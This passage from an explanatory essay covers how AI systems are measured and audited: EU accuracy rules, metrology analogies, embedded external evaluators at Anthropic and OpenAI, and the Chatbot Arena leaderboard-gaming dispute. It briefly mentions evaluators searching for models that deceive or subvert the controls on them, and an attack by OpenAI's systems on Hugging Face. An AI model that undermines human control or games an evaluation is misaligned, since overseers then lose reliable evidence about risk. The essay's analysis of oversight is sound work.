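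| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies work with outside auditors or evaluators | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary |

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. In an EU office, the program that looks for overpaid claims would probably count. An assistant that only explains the rules might not, though that could change if the office let it approve claims.

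Article 15 does not specify an appropriate level of accuracy. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies fell behind schedule, which was a main reason for the postponement. Without a standard, a provider can declare a figure that is true but almost useless. For example, a program that looks for rare cases of hardship can have high accuracy even if it finds none of them.

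The EU code sets stricter requirements for the quality of a test. It distinguishes internal validity, which means that the result isn't caused by flaws in the test, from external validity, which means that the result is evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that someone with the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results. The office's 400 answers would do fairly well on internal validity and reproducibility if the office kept its rubric and sampling program. Their external validity depends on how closely next month's questions resemble the ones already answered.

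The accord's signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had until the end of the month to hire auditors. An auditor normally checks a company against a standard, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January.

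None of the four sets a limit like the office's 12%. The organisation chooses many of the criteria it will be assessed against, as it does under clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001.

### Traceability, reference materials and accreditation

In ordinary metrology, a buyer doesn't have to trust a seller's choices this much. A greengrocer's scale is checked against known weights, which a laboratory has compared with more accurate ones, and so on up to a national standard and the definition of the kilogram. Each comparison adds a stated uncertainty. This documented, unbroken chain is called traceability, and it ensures that a kilogram means the same thing in two unconnected shops.

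Some measurements use a reference material, a stable substance with a known value. For example, NIST sells frozen human serum with a certified amount of glucose, which a medical laboratory can use to check its readings. An outside body such as UKAS can also accredit the laboratory for particular tests after examining its staff, equipment, methods and uncertainty calculations against ISO/IEC 17025.

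AI testing has partial equivalents. The office can trace a verdict on one of the assistant's answers through a specialist and a rubric to the text of the law, but it can't quantify the uncertainty of every link in that chain. Two offices that each report 10% may also have counted different things.

For checking graders, a set of answers with agreed verdicts can serve the same purpose as the serum. Unlike the serum, the set goes out of date every April, when the payment rates change, and it becomes useless for checking an AI grader that has seen it in training. Evaluators can also compare laboratories using a model with downloadable weights. Two laboratories that run the same weights under the same protocol should get the same score, within the uncertainty. If their scores differ, one of them has probably made a mistake. Matching scores don't rule out a mistake, since both laboratories could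 have made the same one.

Accreditation could work quite soon for a quantity like the error share, since a laboratory can show that it samples, marks and calculates competently. Accreditation would not show that the error share is the right thing to measure. For the most serious risks, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make structured claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute.

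### Who does the measuring

Until such methods exist, a reader has to rely more on whoever did the measuring. The office's supplier wants its assistant to pass, and the office's staff may want the project to succeed. One safeguard that takes little work is to have an outsider pick 50 of the 400 answers at random and mark them again. If the specialists had missed errors in 5% of the answers, a careful outsider would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of those errors.

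AI developers have begun to give outsiders much deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why. Outside evaluators used to see mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, some of the most serious risks may already have arisen inside the company. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says tests this late could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

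On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff moved into the company and that it cannot veto their conclusions. However, Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

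In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has the assurance case's claim and part of its argument, but must take much of the evidence on trust.

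That trust has some basis. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies have given it access and computing credits. It was also free to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether this affected the findings, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be useful.

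OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its own pilot in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and a selection of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It covers computing and workspace but does not otherwise pay Transluce. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's.

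Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise from those models, the public version will omit important evidence about those risks. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project with six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models subvert the controls on them. Apollo and OpenAI soon disagreed about its scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI now took the assignment to cover "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its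 Independent Safety Audit* (2026). If Meinke is right, a clean result would cover little of what Apollo set out to test. Outsiders know about the dispute because Apollo secured the right to explain the project's limits in public.

Conversations with employees matter as well as data. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell assessors what they are missing, but that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

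Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. So each company negotiates its own terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that two developers sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, after their leaders had publicly endorsed editorial independence. The developers' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be the best evidence of a risk.

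*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published by the US think tank Brookings in September 2026, is about how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. An evaluator with access to a company's offices and computers still needs a defined quantity, a protocol and a stated uncertainty. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

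The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses on who chooses the evaluator. It points out that nobody relies on carmakers' own word for crash safety, whereas AI companies either test their models themselves or pick the firm that does. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Auditors would then have less reason to be lenient, because they wouldn't depend on the companies they audit for their next contract.

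The proposal would fix that incentive, but the fees would be voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out unless a law or their customers pushed them to join. Accrediting people also requires agreed methods, and according to Cotra the most important ones don't exist yet. A clearinghouse might start with narrower quantities and add others as the methods mature.

### When passing pays

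An independent evaluator can remove one source of bias, but developers can still learn to do well on the measure. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some providers could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. Those providers also got more data from the Arena. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its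 win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They want the operators to publish every score permanently, limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at once, and choose models for comparison in a way that reduces uncertainty instead of favouring large companies.

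The operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use it. It puts the share of open models at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. The two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models only, and adding models with downloadable weights brings their figure to 38.6%. LMArena also objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the training result doesn't directly apply to human votes. That objection is fair, but the result still suggests that practice on Arena-style questions helps.

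The main dispute is how much a provider gains by picking the best of many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 100 rating points from 20 versions. LMArena replies that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the effect shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

A rough calculation supports LMArena on the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high on average. A gain of 100 points from 20 versions would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of over 50 points, far more than chance produces, so voters would have to really prefer some versions to others.

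New votes correct for luck, but they don't correct for the more worrying possibility that a developer chose a model because it pleases voters, perhaps with a friendlier tone or longer answers. The model's rating then still reflects what voters prefer, but is a worse measure of how useful the model is. LMArena says that helping providers find their best models is a good thing, which is true only to the extent that voters prefer more useful models. The software developer Willison was disappointed that the operators' first public reply did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the winner.

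LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. The label accounts for luck in the score, but readers still wouldn't see the scores of the versions the provider didn't choose.

The benefits office could create the same incentive by paying its supplier a bonus for passing. Suppose the supplier has 20 versions of the assistant, all with a true error share of 14%, and may test each on 400 new questions. Under simple acceptance, the chance that at least one version passes would be about 95%. Guarded acceptance would cut that to about 8%, and hiding the test data would make it harder for the supplier to tune a version to the questions. The office could also require the supplier to report every attempt and hold back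 the bonus until specialists have marked a few months of live answers.
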